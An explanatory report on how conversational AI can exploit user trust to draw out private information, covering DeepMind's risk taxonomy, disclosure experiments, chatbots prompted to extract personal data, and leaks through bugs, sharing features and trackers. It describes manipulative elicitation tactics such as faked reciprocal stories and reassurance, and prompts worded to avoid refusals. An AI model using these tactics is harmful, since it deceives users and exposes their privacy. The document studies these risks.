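# How conversational AI agents can exploit user trust to obtain private information

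## The 2021 warning and the evidence behind it

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a computer system that talks with people in ordinary language. Older ones mostly followed scripts, while most current ones run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People use conversation to confide as well as to ask for facts, so a chatbot may collect things they might not type into a web form. The privacy concern is that people who trust a chatbot may tell it private things, and that it could steer them into telling it more.

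Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, gave an early and detailed statement of this concern in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). The paper listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, information hazards, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, and automation and the environment. They wanted to help laboratories make responsible decisions, inform public debate and guide work on remedies, and they deliberately left out the technology's benefits. They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and noted that most chatbots of the day did not use language models, so much of what they wrote about chatbots was extrapolation.

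The warning about trust belongs to the fifth area, human-computer interaction harms, which covers what can go wrong when people trust a system too much or treat it as human. The section containing it, "Creating avenues for exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation", opens with an invented exchange in which a user asks what to cook for dinner. The agent replies that it depends on the user's mood and asks how they are feeling today.

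A user who came for a recipe now has to report their emotional state to get one, or thinks they have to. The question seems harmless because mood does affect what people want to eat, but asking what was in the fridge would have helped at least as much in choosing a recipe and revealed much less to the operator.

### Three routes to a disclosure

Weidinger and colleagues described three ways in which users might come to reveal thoughts, opinions or emotions that are otherwise hard to get at.

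One form of trust is the kind people place in each other. It depends on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to a system, or responding to it socially while knowing it is a machine. Users therefore don't have to be fooled into thinking the system is human. Weidinger and colleagues cited 2012 work by Kim and Sundar on "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which users respond more socially to a more human-like chatbot even though they know it is a machine.

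People may also confide in a chatbot because they don't expect it to judge them. They keep things from one another because they fear stigma, and a chatbot is outside the social groups in which a confession could harm them. The evidence offered for this was a remark by Alison Darcy, the founder of the mental-health chatbot company Woebot: "when you remove the human, you remove the stigma entirely". Darcy had a product to promote, and "entirely" may overstate the effect, but the idea is plausible enough to test.

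The remaining route is steering the user through nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used "nudging" to mean influencing a choice through how it is presented, without forbidding any option or much changing the incentives. In conversation, a speaker can nudge by picking the topic or framing a question. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that a chatbot could "in theory" lead the conversation towards subjects that reveal more. The dinner question fits Thaler and Sunstein's definition, since the user is free to ignore it. Weidinger and colleagues also quoted a harsher definition by Hausman and Welch, in which nudging means using flaws in human judgement. The mood question less clearly meets that definition, because answering a polite question is hardly an error.

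A chatbot can also steer users toward revealing private information without its designer intending it. Weidinger and colleagues listed unintended nudging among the hazards and compared chatbots to the recommender systems of video platforms, which companies tune to increase measures such as viewing time. If a company tuned a chatbot the same way, and personal questions happened to keep people talking, the chatbot could end up asking a lot of them.

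The paper warned that someone who captured what users revealed in conversation could later use it for surveillance or to build addictive applications. It classified each risk it listed as either "observed" or "anticipated". This one was classified as anticipated, and the paper called for further analysis of how likely it was and under what circumstances it would matter.

The phrase "exploiting user trust" covers several events that can happen separately. Suppose the user answers the dinner question by saying that they have felt low since their divorce. This is *disclosure*, which means that a user tells the agent something private, whether or not the agent asked. If the question led the user to say more than they otherwise would have, *elicitation* also occurred. If the remark later reaches people the user did not mean to tell, through a security flaw, a product feature or a court order,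 that is *exposure*. *Exploitation* means that someone uses the trust, or what it produced, for ends that are not the user's own. For example, the operator might start sending notifications on the evenings when this user tends to be lonely, because lonely users stay longer.

Any of these can occur without most of the others. A user can volunteer private information that later leaks by accident. A chatbot can ask probing questions for the same reasons a good nurse would, without anyone misusing the answers. An operator can exploit what it knows about a user without sharing it with outsiders.

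### Neighbouring risks

Three other risks in the same taxonomy involve private information or trust and are easy to confuse with this one. The clearest descriptions are in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), the shorter version presented at the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

A language model can leak its training data. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, output phone numbers and email addresses from web pages it was trained on. Such leaks can affect people who have never used a chatbot. A model can also help someone use the way a user writes to infer private facts, such as political leanings, age or health, that the user has not knowingly disclosed. These inferences can do harm even when they are wrong.

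Scams are the most closely related risk. A criminal can use a model to keep up a conversation with a victim over many rounds, and the section on fraud in Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 paper refers to the section on user trust. A scammer's chatbot and a companion app might well produce the same sentences, but they differ in who runs the system and what the user knows about it. A scammer means the victim harm and hides it, while the user in the dinner example has chosen an ordinary product from a company that may have no bad intentions.

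The remedies differ too. Developers can reduce leaks by redacting the training data, but redaction doesn't protect a person who types a secret into the chat window.

### What changed in 2022

In the FAccT version, Weidinger and colleagues renamed the risk "Avenues for exploiting user trust and accessing more private information" and made nudging, deception and manipulation a separate risk. They kept the label "anticipated" for both, now defining it to mean risks not yet observed in language models but likely enough to merit attention.

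The split made the list tidier but dropped the claim that a chatbot might steer a conversation towards revealing topics, which was the point of the dinner example. The paragraph on private information covers only what users reveal when they trust an agent or do not fear it, and the paragraph on nudging covers deception and cognitive biases.

The authors also added a sentence that tries to reconcile the other two routes. They suggested that people share intimate details more openly when an agent seems human-like but they still recognise it as artificial, because they are then less afraid of social judgement. This is a reasonable attempt, because making an agent seem more human should increase interpersonal trust but reduce the relief from judgement. If a designer gives a chatbot a name and a face, users may confide more because it seems like a friend, or less because they feel observed.

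Both could be true if the effects come from different features. A warm manner might invite trust, while knowing that nobody is listening might remove the fear. "Human-like" would then cover several features, and an experiment on it could come out either way depending on which one the researchers changed.

### The experiments

As evidence that trust can lead users to disclose private information, Weidinger and colleagues relied on a study by Ischen and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. According to Weidinger and colleagues, the study found that people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. Ischen described the result more modestly in *Persuasive agents* (2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the study as a chapter.

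Participants in an online survey received a recommendation from a chatbot with human-like cues, a chatbot without them, or an interactive website. The cues were features such as a name, a picture or an acknowledgment of what the user had just said. Overall, people felt equally comfortable disclosing personal information in all three conditions. Weidinger and colleagues reported an indirect effect. The cues made a chatbot seem more human-like, people who saw it as more human-like had fewer privacy concerns, and people with fewer concerns were more willing to disclose. Ischen described these effects as small.

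A study can find an indirect effect without an overall one, because a second path can offset the first or the indirect effect can be too weak to show up in the total. An indirect effect alone is weaker evidence, though, because the researchers controlled which chatbot people got but not how human it seemed to each person. People who readily see a chatbot as friendly may be more willing to disclose for other reasons.

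The comparison with the website fits the trust route less well. Conversation did not make the chatbots seem more human than the site, and the chatbot without cues seemed less human. People also found that chatbot less invasive of their privacy than the website, and lower perceived invasiveness was associated with more disclosure. So the same experiment found a small push towards disclosure from seeming human and another from a chatbot that did not seem human. It also measured how comfortable people felt about disclosing information to something that recommends products, which is different from confiding a fear or a diagnosis.

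Sannon, Stoll and colleagues (2018), in *How Personification and Interactivity Influence Stress-Related Disclosures to Conversational Agents*, studied information closer to the kind the DeepMind researchers had in mind. They asked 441 people to describe a recent stressful experience to a plain survey, a chatbot without a persona, or a chatbot with one, and then coded the answers. The chatbot with a persona was twice as likely as the others to get answers with very little detail, and people told it about fewer problems from home life. This looks like reticence, the opposite of what the trust route predicts. But people also told this chatbot about more money problems and more chronic problems, neither of which is trivial to admit. The study was exploratory. It counts against the simple idea that a persona makes people disclose more, but it doesn't establish that a persona makes them disclose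 less.

The idea that people disclose more when they don't feel judged had better support, from a 2014 study by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues titled *It's Only a Computer*. Participants went through a health-screening interview with a virtual human. The researchers led some of them to believe that the interviewer was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who thought it was automated said they were less afraid to disclose and tried less to manage the impression they made. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

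Participants in both groups faced a human-looking interviewer, so the difference between the groups came from what they thought was controlling it rather than from its appearance. The result also fits the 2022 suggestion rather well, since the interviewer looked human and the participants who thought it was a machine were more forthcoming.

An AI that does not judge people can still share what they tell it, and people seem to notice this risk. Across nine experiments, Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli found that customers trusted a brand less after disclosing information to its AI, because they inferred that the AI would share it.

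Later experiments have not settled whether a human-like appearance raises or lowers disclosure. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023), researchers reviewed earlier studies in which a human face typically lowered disclosure, and they predicted that people would disclose less to a chatbot with a strongly human appearance than to one with little or no human appearance. But a small stylised photo of a woman drew broader and deeper answers than a robot picture or a plain filled circle, according to a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, a human-like conversational style raised people's reported tendency to disclose, which was higher when the chatbot's appearance matched its style. Together with the Amsterdam and Sannon results, these findings do not show a dependable effect of human-likeness. The effect seems to depend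 on which cues are used, how they are combined and what sort of secret is involved.

People may also lower their guard for reasons that have little to do with whether a chatbot seems like a human or a machine. Weidinger and colleagues cited a study by Van den Broeck and colleagues in which users minded intrusive customer-service chatbots less when they found them helpful. Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns* describes a study of sign-up for a mobile app, where more interactivity made the app feel more playful and users less worried about privacy. Usefulness and fun would explain a good deal of disclosure even if users felt no bond with the chatbot.

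Steering had the least evidence of the three. The 2021 report cites a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which two software agents negotiated with each other in ordinary language and learned through training to deceive, although nobody had designed them to. The experiment involved no people and no private information.

Ling and Björling, in work on a social robot for sharing stress, reviewed research showing that people are more likely to disclose something when the other party does too, whether that party is a human or a machine. A chatbot could therefore plausibly elicit a confession by inventing one of its own. Some researchers were openly working on ways to encourage disclosure for benign reasons. Buckley's *Sharing Secrets with Agents* described a project on how a chatbot's characteristics could maximise the depth and accuracy of sensitive disclosures, for services that work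 better when people are frank, and acknowledged the privacy concerns. Lee's 2021 computer science dissertation, *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*, made disclosure a design goal.

Engineers were thus already trying to build systems that elicit information when DeepMind's researchers listed elicitation as a risk. But the researchers could not cite an experiment in which someone had built a chatbot to extract personal details from people and counted how many they disclosed.

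## What people tell chatbots, and whether chatbots can draw out more

People tell chatbots private things without encouragement, so any test of whether a chatbot can draw out more has to start from how much people volunteer. Conversation logs and surveys both give some idea of that, but they measure different things.

### What the logs contain

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), an early study of real chatbot conversations, analysed about 5,000 from WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's creators gave people free access to the models in return for permission to share the chats. The sample was in English and included no more than one conversation per internet address, so that heavy users wouldn't dominate it. GPT-4 labelled each conversation by task, such as translation or story writing, and by sensitive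 topic, such as health or sex. In hand checks of 20 conversations per label, the labels were right a little under 90% of the time. A separate commercial tool searched for identifying details such as names, addresses and account numbers.

The tool flagged identifying details in over 70% of queries, and almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that such tools aren't designed to catch. Identifying details appeared in mundane tasks too, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People may paste in a whole email or file without thinking about what else is in it.

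Most of the items behind the 70% figure were names of people and organisations, and many came from stories and may be fictional, so the figure doesn't show that 70% of users confided something. The topic labels have a similar problem, because they record what a conversation is about, whether or not the user reveals anything personal. One user asked about the age requirement for taking steroids in Estonia, which counts as a health conversation (4.1% of the sample) but reveals little for certain about the user. Another wrote that they were lonely and that their parents were divorcing, which is plainly a disclosure. The tool also missed very important information, such as drug habits and the sexual preferences people reveal when they ask for erotic stories.

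WildChat's users may not be typical either. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspected that some people used the service to keep erotic requests and attempts to get around a model's rules off their own OpenAI accounts. Others may have been more guarded than usual because they had agreed to share their chats. Nearly 95% of WildChat users had only one conversation, so the collection shows little about what people confide once they use a chatbot regularly.

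Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, came closer to observing ordinary use. They paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories and donate them. The participants used their right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The histories held about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, and the participants had written most of them before they knew a researcher would read them. The sample has its own bias, since it includes only active users, and people with a lot to hide may have declined to take part.

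Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, followed by finance at 9.4%. Mental health accounted for 5.7%. These figures again include general questions, such as how to calculate a tax bill. Karnam and colleagues also used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to look for personal data in what users wrote. It found personal data in 35% of all conversations, 51% of those about health and more than half of those about mental health. A health conversation counts toward the 51% even if the user mentions only where they live, so the figure doesn't measure how often people described their own symptoms. The model's labels for personal data were right about 79% of the time.

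Disclosure also grew. Early in the period, 60% to 70% of participants revealed some personal data, and by the end more than 90% did.

### What users report

Surveys produce larger numbers because they count people instead of conversations. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users which topics they often discussed with it. Of these users, 47% named health or wellness advice, 35% personal finances, 27% mental health support, 21% personal relationships and only 6% sexual topics. Erotic writing appears often in WildChat, so some respondents may have chosen not to report sexual topics, though the survey respondents and WildChat users are also different groups.

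*PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey by Zufferey and colleagues that asked how often people share particular kinds of data. The 277 chatbot users in that analysis reported sharing fairly little overall. They said they often shared details about their job or education but rarely shared passwords, religion or political views.

According to a newer survey, DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of chatbot users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. Among AI enthusiasts, the figure is 56%. DuckDuckGo has an interest in this result because it sells privacy products, but the many conversations about mental health in the logs make the finding hard to dismiss.

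### Chatbots built to extract

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that DeepMind's researchers lacked in 2021. The team made 12 chatbots by combining each of three openly available language models with each of four system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a user starts talking to it.

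One prompt produced an ordinary assistant, which Zhan and colleagues called benign. The other three told the model to collect personal information. The "direct" chatbots kept asking for it. The "user-benefit" chatbots dealt with the user's request and then asked. The "reciprocal" chatbots did the same, but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured users that they would not be judged and that what they said would stay confidential. The reciprocal design combined two of the routes in the 2021 warning, interpersonal trust and freedom from judgement, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

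The researchers randomly assigned each of 502 people to one chatbot and told them only that the study was about their experience of using it. Participants could talk about whatever they liked. Software then counted the personal details in each dialogue.

Most people who talked to a benign chatbot disclosed close to nothing. All three types of chatbot designed to extract information obtained significantly more. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them, and the reciprocal chatbots collected less than those two but more than the benign one. The researchers had predicted that the user-benefit chatbots would collect the most. The largest of the three models obtained more information than the two smaller ones, partly because it tended to ask several questions at once.

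In the two most productive conditions, more than 90% of participants disclosed something. For comparison, the researchers offered 50 other people a form that would supposedly make their chat more personalised, and only 24% gave any information. However, the form had a skip button, whereas a person who doesn't want to answer a question in conversation has to ignore it or refuse.

Much of what people disclosed was fairly mild. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, while health conditions and income were less common.

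Users gave the extracting chatbots more personal data than the benign ones mostly because the benign ones seldom asked for it. Comparing the three extracting designs is more useful for judging the role of trust, because they all asked about equally often. The friendliest of them obtained less information than the blunt one.

Friendliness did change how people felt and how honest they were. Participants rated the direct and user-benefit chatbots as riskier, and thought they asked for too much and asked less relevant questions. They trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones, and were no more likely to report giving them false information.

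Participants showed signs of discomfort in 33.6% of dialogues with direct chatbots and 19% of those with user-benefit chatbots. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote. Some refused to answer. Others gave a false name and said it was false, or gave vague answers, such as an age range or "Europe" instead of a country. Many kept disclosing information even though they thought the chatbot was asking for too much. The reciprocal chatbots drew far fewer complaints, although a few people found their stories inauthentic, and one asked why an AI needed the information at all. This fits with *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), which found that the benefits of reciprocal disclosure depended on whether the chatbot's own disclosures seemed relevant and appropriate.

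Zhan and colleagues checked some of the answers against demographic records from Prolific, the platform that had supplied the participants. They could check 41 of the people who admitted giving false data, and the records confirmed that 40 had done so. Of those 40, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one. The benign figure means little because those chatbots hardly asked for personal data, but the difference between the reciprocal chatbots and the other two designs meant to extract it is large.

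The best strategy depends on what the operator wants. Direct questions get more answers, while a sympathetic manner gets fewer but more truthful ones and arouses less suspicion. The researchers could check only basic demographic details, so they could not tell which approach produced more accurate information in total.

The setting also limits what the experiment can show about everyday life. Participants received $4 for about 20 minutes and may have answered questions to be cooperative or because they trusted the university. But many lied about facts that Prolific already held, so they weren't treating the exchange as harmless. A single session also can't show whether people open up to a sympathetic chatbot over weeks, which is when a bond would matter most.

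*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication, with an experiment in Chinese involving 84 people. Its chatbots helped with study, work or everyday tasks while trying to obtain a particular kind of personal information. Chatbots that used persuasive tactics obtained it in 61.7% of dialogues, compared with 20.2% for an equally unobtrusive version without the tactics. The most effective version adapted its approach to each user, and participants did not trust it significantly less than the plain version. The researchers didn't verify the answers, though participants said afterwards that their answers were genuine. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that people can deliberately build chatbots that extract personal details, and that users may not think worse of those chatbots for it.

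### Whether ordinary products do the same

Neither experiment shows that a commercial chatbot extracts information unless instructed to. The models in Zhan and colleagues' study refused when told directly to collect personal data, so the researchers had to word the prompts to avoid refusals.

The best evidence on an ordinary product comes from the donated ChatGPT histories. Karnam and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT ended a reply with a question or suggestion, and how often users followed it. Users followed at least one of these prompts in about 11% of conversations before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and in almost 50% afterwards. They disclosed personal data in about 60% of the conversations in which they followed a prompt, and in about 40% of those in which ChatGPT offered prompts but they followed none.

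Users also revealed personal data more often when ChatGPT used human-like language, such as saying it was glad or sorry (26% of turns, compared with 20% when it didn't). When people treated it as a companion, the figure was over 35%.

These are correlations, and there are good reasons to doubt that the follow-up questions caused all of the extra disclosure. A long conversation gives a user more chances both to accept a suggestion and to mention something private. People who want to talk about a breakup may also be more inclined to treat ChatGPT as a companion. Part of the correlation also comes from the method, because Karnam and colleagues counted a user as steered if they supplied information that ChatGPT had asked for, which will sometimes have been personal. An experiment that switched off follow-up questions for a random half of users would be far more convincing, and a company such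 as OpenAI could easily run one.

Companies can also ask for private information openly. In July 2026 OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, which CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes as a dedicated space for medical records. Such a space could gather more sensitive information than friendly questions would, without a chatbot having to steer the conversation.

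### Confiding without trusting

Many users seem to confide in chatbots without much trust, whereas the 2021 warning was about people who confide because they trust the chatbot. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they rated the statement that their chats would stay private at 40, on a scale where 0 meant strong disagreement and 50 was neutral. Many of the respondents nevertheless discussed their health, money and state of mind with ChatGPT. National polls show a similar pattern. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reported growing use of AI for information about people's own health, alongside continuing scepticism about AI companies.

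One explanation is that the studies asked about different kinds of trust. Zhan and colleagues asked mainly about trust in the chatbot, while Tran and colleagues asked whether the chats would stay private. A person can find a chatbot kind and sensible while doubting the company that stores the conversation, so the results don't conflict.

People may also confide in chatbots because they need help that is hard to get elsewhere. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that about as many American adults turn to AI for health information as to social media, and that many of them do so because health care is expensive or hard to get. Someone who can't afford a doctor may describe their symptoms to a chatbot even if they dislike its privacy policy.

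The survey averages don't rule out a role for trust, though. Answers about whether chats would stay private varied widely, so many respondents expected privacy, and they may be the people who confide most.

### Benefits and warnings

People often benefit from telling chatbots private information. A chatbot can't give useful advice about a medicine, for example, unless the user says what else they take. Yam reported for the Pew Research Center in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, though people can be satisfied with bad advice. But Yam's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help.

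In an experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018), people talked about either their feelings or facts with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. Talking about feelings had equivalent effects whichever they believed, which suggests that people can get the usual emotional benefits of confiding from something they take to be a machine.

A chatbot that never asked personal questions would be a worse product. Whether a question is objectionable depends on whether the answer helps the user. For example, one of Zhan and colleagues' participants wanted advice on changing jobs and expected the chatbot to ask about their skills, but it asked for their name and age.

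Some researchers hope to protect users by warning them before they send a message. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a project that used nearly 250,000 real queries to train and test small models to detect private information. The models pick out the revealing words and can run on a person's own device, so checking a message doesn't require sending it to anyone. With the right training, they detected privacy risks better than much larger cloud-based models.

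The Buffalo researchers tested detection but did not test whether a warning would change what people send. Participants in Zhan and colleagues' study often noticed that a chatbot was asking for too much and answered anyway. A warning might work better if it came with a practical alternative, such as a version of the message with the employer's name removed.

Removing details may not be enough either, because a model can infer facts that the user never states. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 simulated conversations about mental health. One language model played each user, based on a profile from a US health survey, and was told to keep personal information private by default. Another model then read the conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, including age,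 occupation and severity of depression. It recovered between 33% and 41% of each profile. A model acting out a profile may drop more hints than a real person would, so the percentages may not apply to real users. But a warning that flags only revealing phrases would miss facts that can be inferred from the conversation as a whole.

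## Where confided conversations have ended up

Someone who tells a chatbot a secret must usually rely on the operator's word about who else will see it. Since 2023, private conversations have reached outsiders through software faults, sharing buttons, tracking scripts and court orders, and companies have begun using them to choose advertisements.

### Faults and break-ins

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of a stranger's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI said later that week that the cause was a bug in redis-py, an open-source program that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch user information from a cache. A cache is a data store that is faster to reach than the main database.

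The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for replies. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could get that reply instead of its own. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type and the user got an error, but sometimes the type matched and the user saw someone else's data. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI had made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made these mix-ups more likely.

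Besides titles, users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug may also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a credit card. OpenAI didn't say how many subscribers that was, but believed that very few people's data had reached someone else. To see these details, a stranger would have had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours.

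OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug, contacted the affected subscribers and apologised. It also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user requesting it. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, cited the incident when it acted against ChatGPT later that month. The incident exposed users' data but did not exploit them, since OpenAI gained nothing from it and most of the people who saw the data found it by accident.

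Later accidents have involved more of what people wrote. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found that the AI platform 302.ai had left 17.6 million files open in online storage. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), they included more than 144,000 chat logs, some containing personal information. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) reported that they also included business documents. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider found the files, whereas in 2023 strangers did see each other's chat titles.

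Criminals have also tried to obtain prompts. Many apps don't run their own language model but send each request to a hosting company, sometimes through an intermediary such as OpenRouter. Between July and November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each contained unique fake passwords, keys or web addresses, so anyone who tried to use one must have got it from the prompt. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reported that attackers had broken into at least three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Intermediaries had also read prompts or passed them to firms that should not have received them, even when the request included an instruction not to retain data.

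OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers and notified potentially affected customers. The company also stopped listing 125 connections to models as keeping no data. OpenRouter itself had not been breached. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, wrote that the thefts had gone on for months. The secrets Dragos planted were credentials, so its test provides little evidence about whether thieves also look for intimate material.

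### Sharing by mistake

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by creating a link to it. In 2025 OpenAI added an opt-in checkbox that also let search engines list the conversation, with a disclaimer that mentioned search results. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 of these conversations, some highly personal. People may have ticked the box without reading the disclaimer, or without imagining that a stranger would ever search for words that brought up their conversation.

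OpenAI removed the option after complaints and called it a "short-lived experiment", as Morris reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (2025). The company said that the risk of accidental oversharing outweighed the benefits and that it was working to get the indexed chats taken down, according to Search Engine Land. OpenAI's website may have added to the confusion. At one point it appeared to have said that shared links were not designed to show up in public search results, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*.

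Removing a page from Google's search results doesn't delete copies that others have made. For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 shared conversations in August 2025 from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini that search engines had indexed and public web archives had preserved. They analysed 100,342 of them with pattern-matching software and a language model, and found data that posed a privacy risk in 8,131, or 8%. Most of it was locations or identifiers such as names. Financial details, health information and login credentials each made up 3% or 4%. The method agreed with expert annotators 77.5% of the time, so these figures are approximate.

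The 8% is much lower than the 35% that Karnam and colleagues found in donated ChatGPT conversations. The two teams used different definitions, but one would expect a gap if people mostly share chats they consider harmless. In longer conversations, 60% of the private details came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggested that people may become less careful as a conversation goes on. Another possibility is that people first describe a problem in general terms and give the details only when they need a finished letter or a specific answer.

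The Meta AI app, released in April 2025, published conversations more conspicuously, in a "Discover" feed that showed some users' chats to everyone else. SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025) described a security researcher's finding that the public chats included home addresses and details of court cases. A 404 Media reporter could easily link almost all of the revealing chats they looked at to real people, because users log in with Instagram or Facebook accounts.

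Meta responded, according to DIGIT, that chats are private by default and appear in the feed only if the user chooses to share them. That is true of the settings but doesn't explain why people would choose to publish their addresses. Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025) attributed this to the design, which had no clear icon or familiar cue to show that a chat was about to become public. More than 10,000 people signed Mozilla's petition asking Meta to fix this. The coverage gives examples but no count of affected users, so the scale is hard to compare with ChatGPT's.

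Both were cases of exposure. Meta's also comes close to exploitation, because the company used people's conversations to show others what its app could do. Whether it was exploitation depends on how many users understood the share button, and Meta was best placed to find that out.

### Trackers on the page

Website owners routinely add tracking scripts to their pages. These small programs, supplied by companies such as Google and Meta, measure visits or the success of advertisements and report back to the supplier. On a shop's website, a script might report that someone looked at a page called "Men's Running Shoes". Many chatbot companies have installed the same scripts on pages where people describe their symptoms.

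*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026, 25 of them general-purpose and 17 specialised in health, law or education. The researchers created accounts, accepted cookies, asked set questions, moved between conversations and recorded everything the browser sent out. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' exact prompts.

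After the user's first message, a chatbot site typically writes a short summary of the conversation and uses it as the web page's title. When the user reopens the conversation, the tracking script registers a page view, reads the title and sends it off, as it would on a shop's site. Returning to an old conversation triggered a leak on all nine platforms the researchers examined in more detail.

Exact prompts leaked in other ways. Some sites used Microsoft Clarity, which records visits so that the site's owner can replay them, and it captured the text in the message box. You.com put the prompt in the page's web address, which trackers collect by default. Each prompt there led to an average of 92 requests that sent the user's words to Google.

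The tracking company can then use an email address to attach a name to the conversation. When a user signs up, a script on the registration form can copy the address and send it to the company along with an identifying number stored in a cookie. If the script later sends a conversation title with the same number, the company can match the title to the address. Some sites first hash the address, converting it into a scrambled code. That doesn't help much when the company already knows the user's email address, because it can hash its own copy and compare the codes.

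On 15 of the 21 leaking platforms, at least one company received the user's email address and either the conversation title or a prompt. In about half of those cases, the two arrived together or shared an identifier. In the rest, the company would have had to link them through something less certain, such as the user's IP address. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and email address in a single request to Meta and to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Health chatbots sent trackers prompts including "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately", which the researchers had written as a test.

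Bekos and colleagues used their own accounts, so they counted platforms rather than affected people. They also tested only free web versions from the eastern United States. Still, the platforms included some of the world's most popular chatbots. Their explanation suggests the problem is a predictable result of ordinary web design, and they thought the capture of conversations was inadvertent. Several companies even stated in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising.

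The platforms' responses suggest that the leaks are easy to stop. During the study, OpenAI and xAI removed the trackers that had been collecting conversation titles from ChatGPT and Grok. TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers got in touch. Four other platforms passed the findings to the relevant teams, and two only acknowledged receiving them.

A smaller audit had found less leakage of conversation text. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and found that 17 shared some information with third parties, though only three sent readable conversation text to Clarity. They stopped after one prompt, so they would have missed titles that leak when a user returns to a conversation. Gemini and Meta AI were among the three chatbots that contacted no third parties, but Google and Meta run large advertising businesses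 themselves, and Gemini sent its page titles to Google's analytics service.

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a September 2026 study of nine major services by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, found that six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps sent conversation web addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties. A leaked address can expose more than a leaked title, because several services put no access controls on some conversation links. A tracker that received one of these links could open it and read the whole conversation.

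LeakyLM, an earlier report from the same institute on four services, shows how much this depends on the provider. Anthropic's Claude sent conversation links to a customer-support company, but only the owner could open them unless they had shared the chat. On Grok, anyone with the link could always open conversations by people who weren't logged in. Declining optional cookies stopped some of the transfers, but ChatGPT still sent logged-in free users' conversation titles and links to Google Analytics.

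LeakyLM found no evidence that tracking companies had read the conversations they could open. The audits therefore show only that the conversations were exposed. It is reasonable to suspect that the companies exploited them, given what they sell, but showing this would take evidence that a confided detail changed an advertisement or a profile.

### Access through the courts

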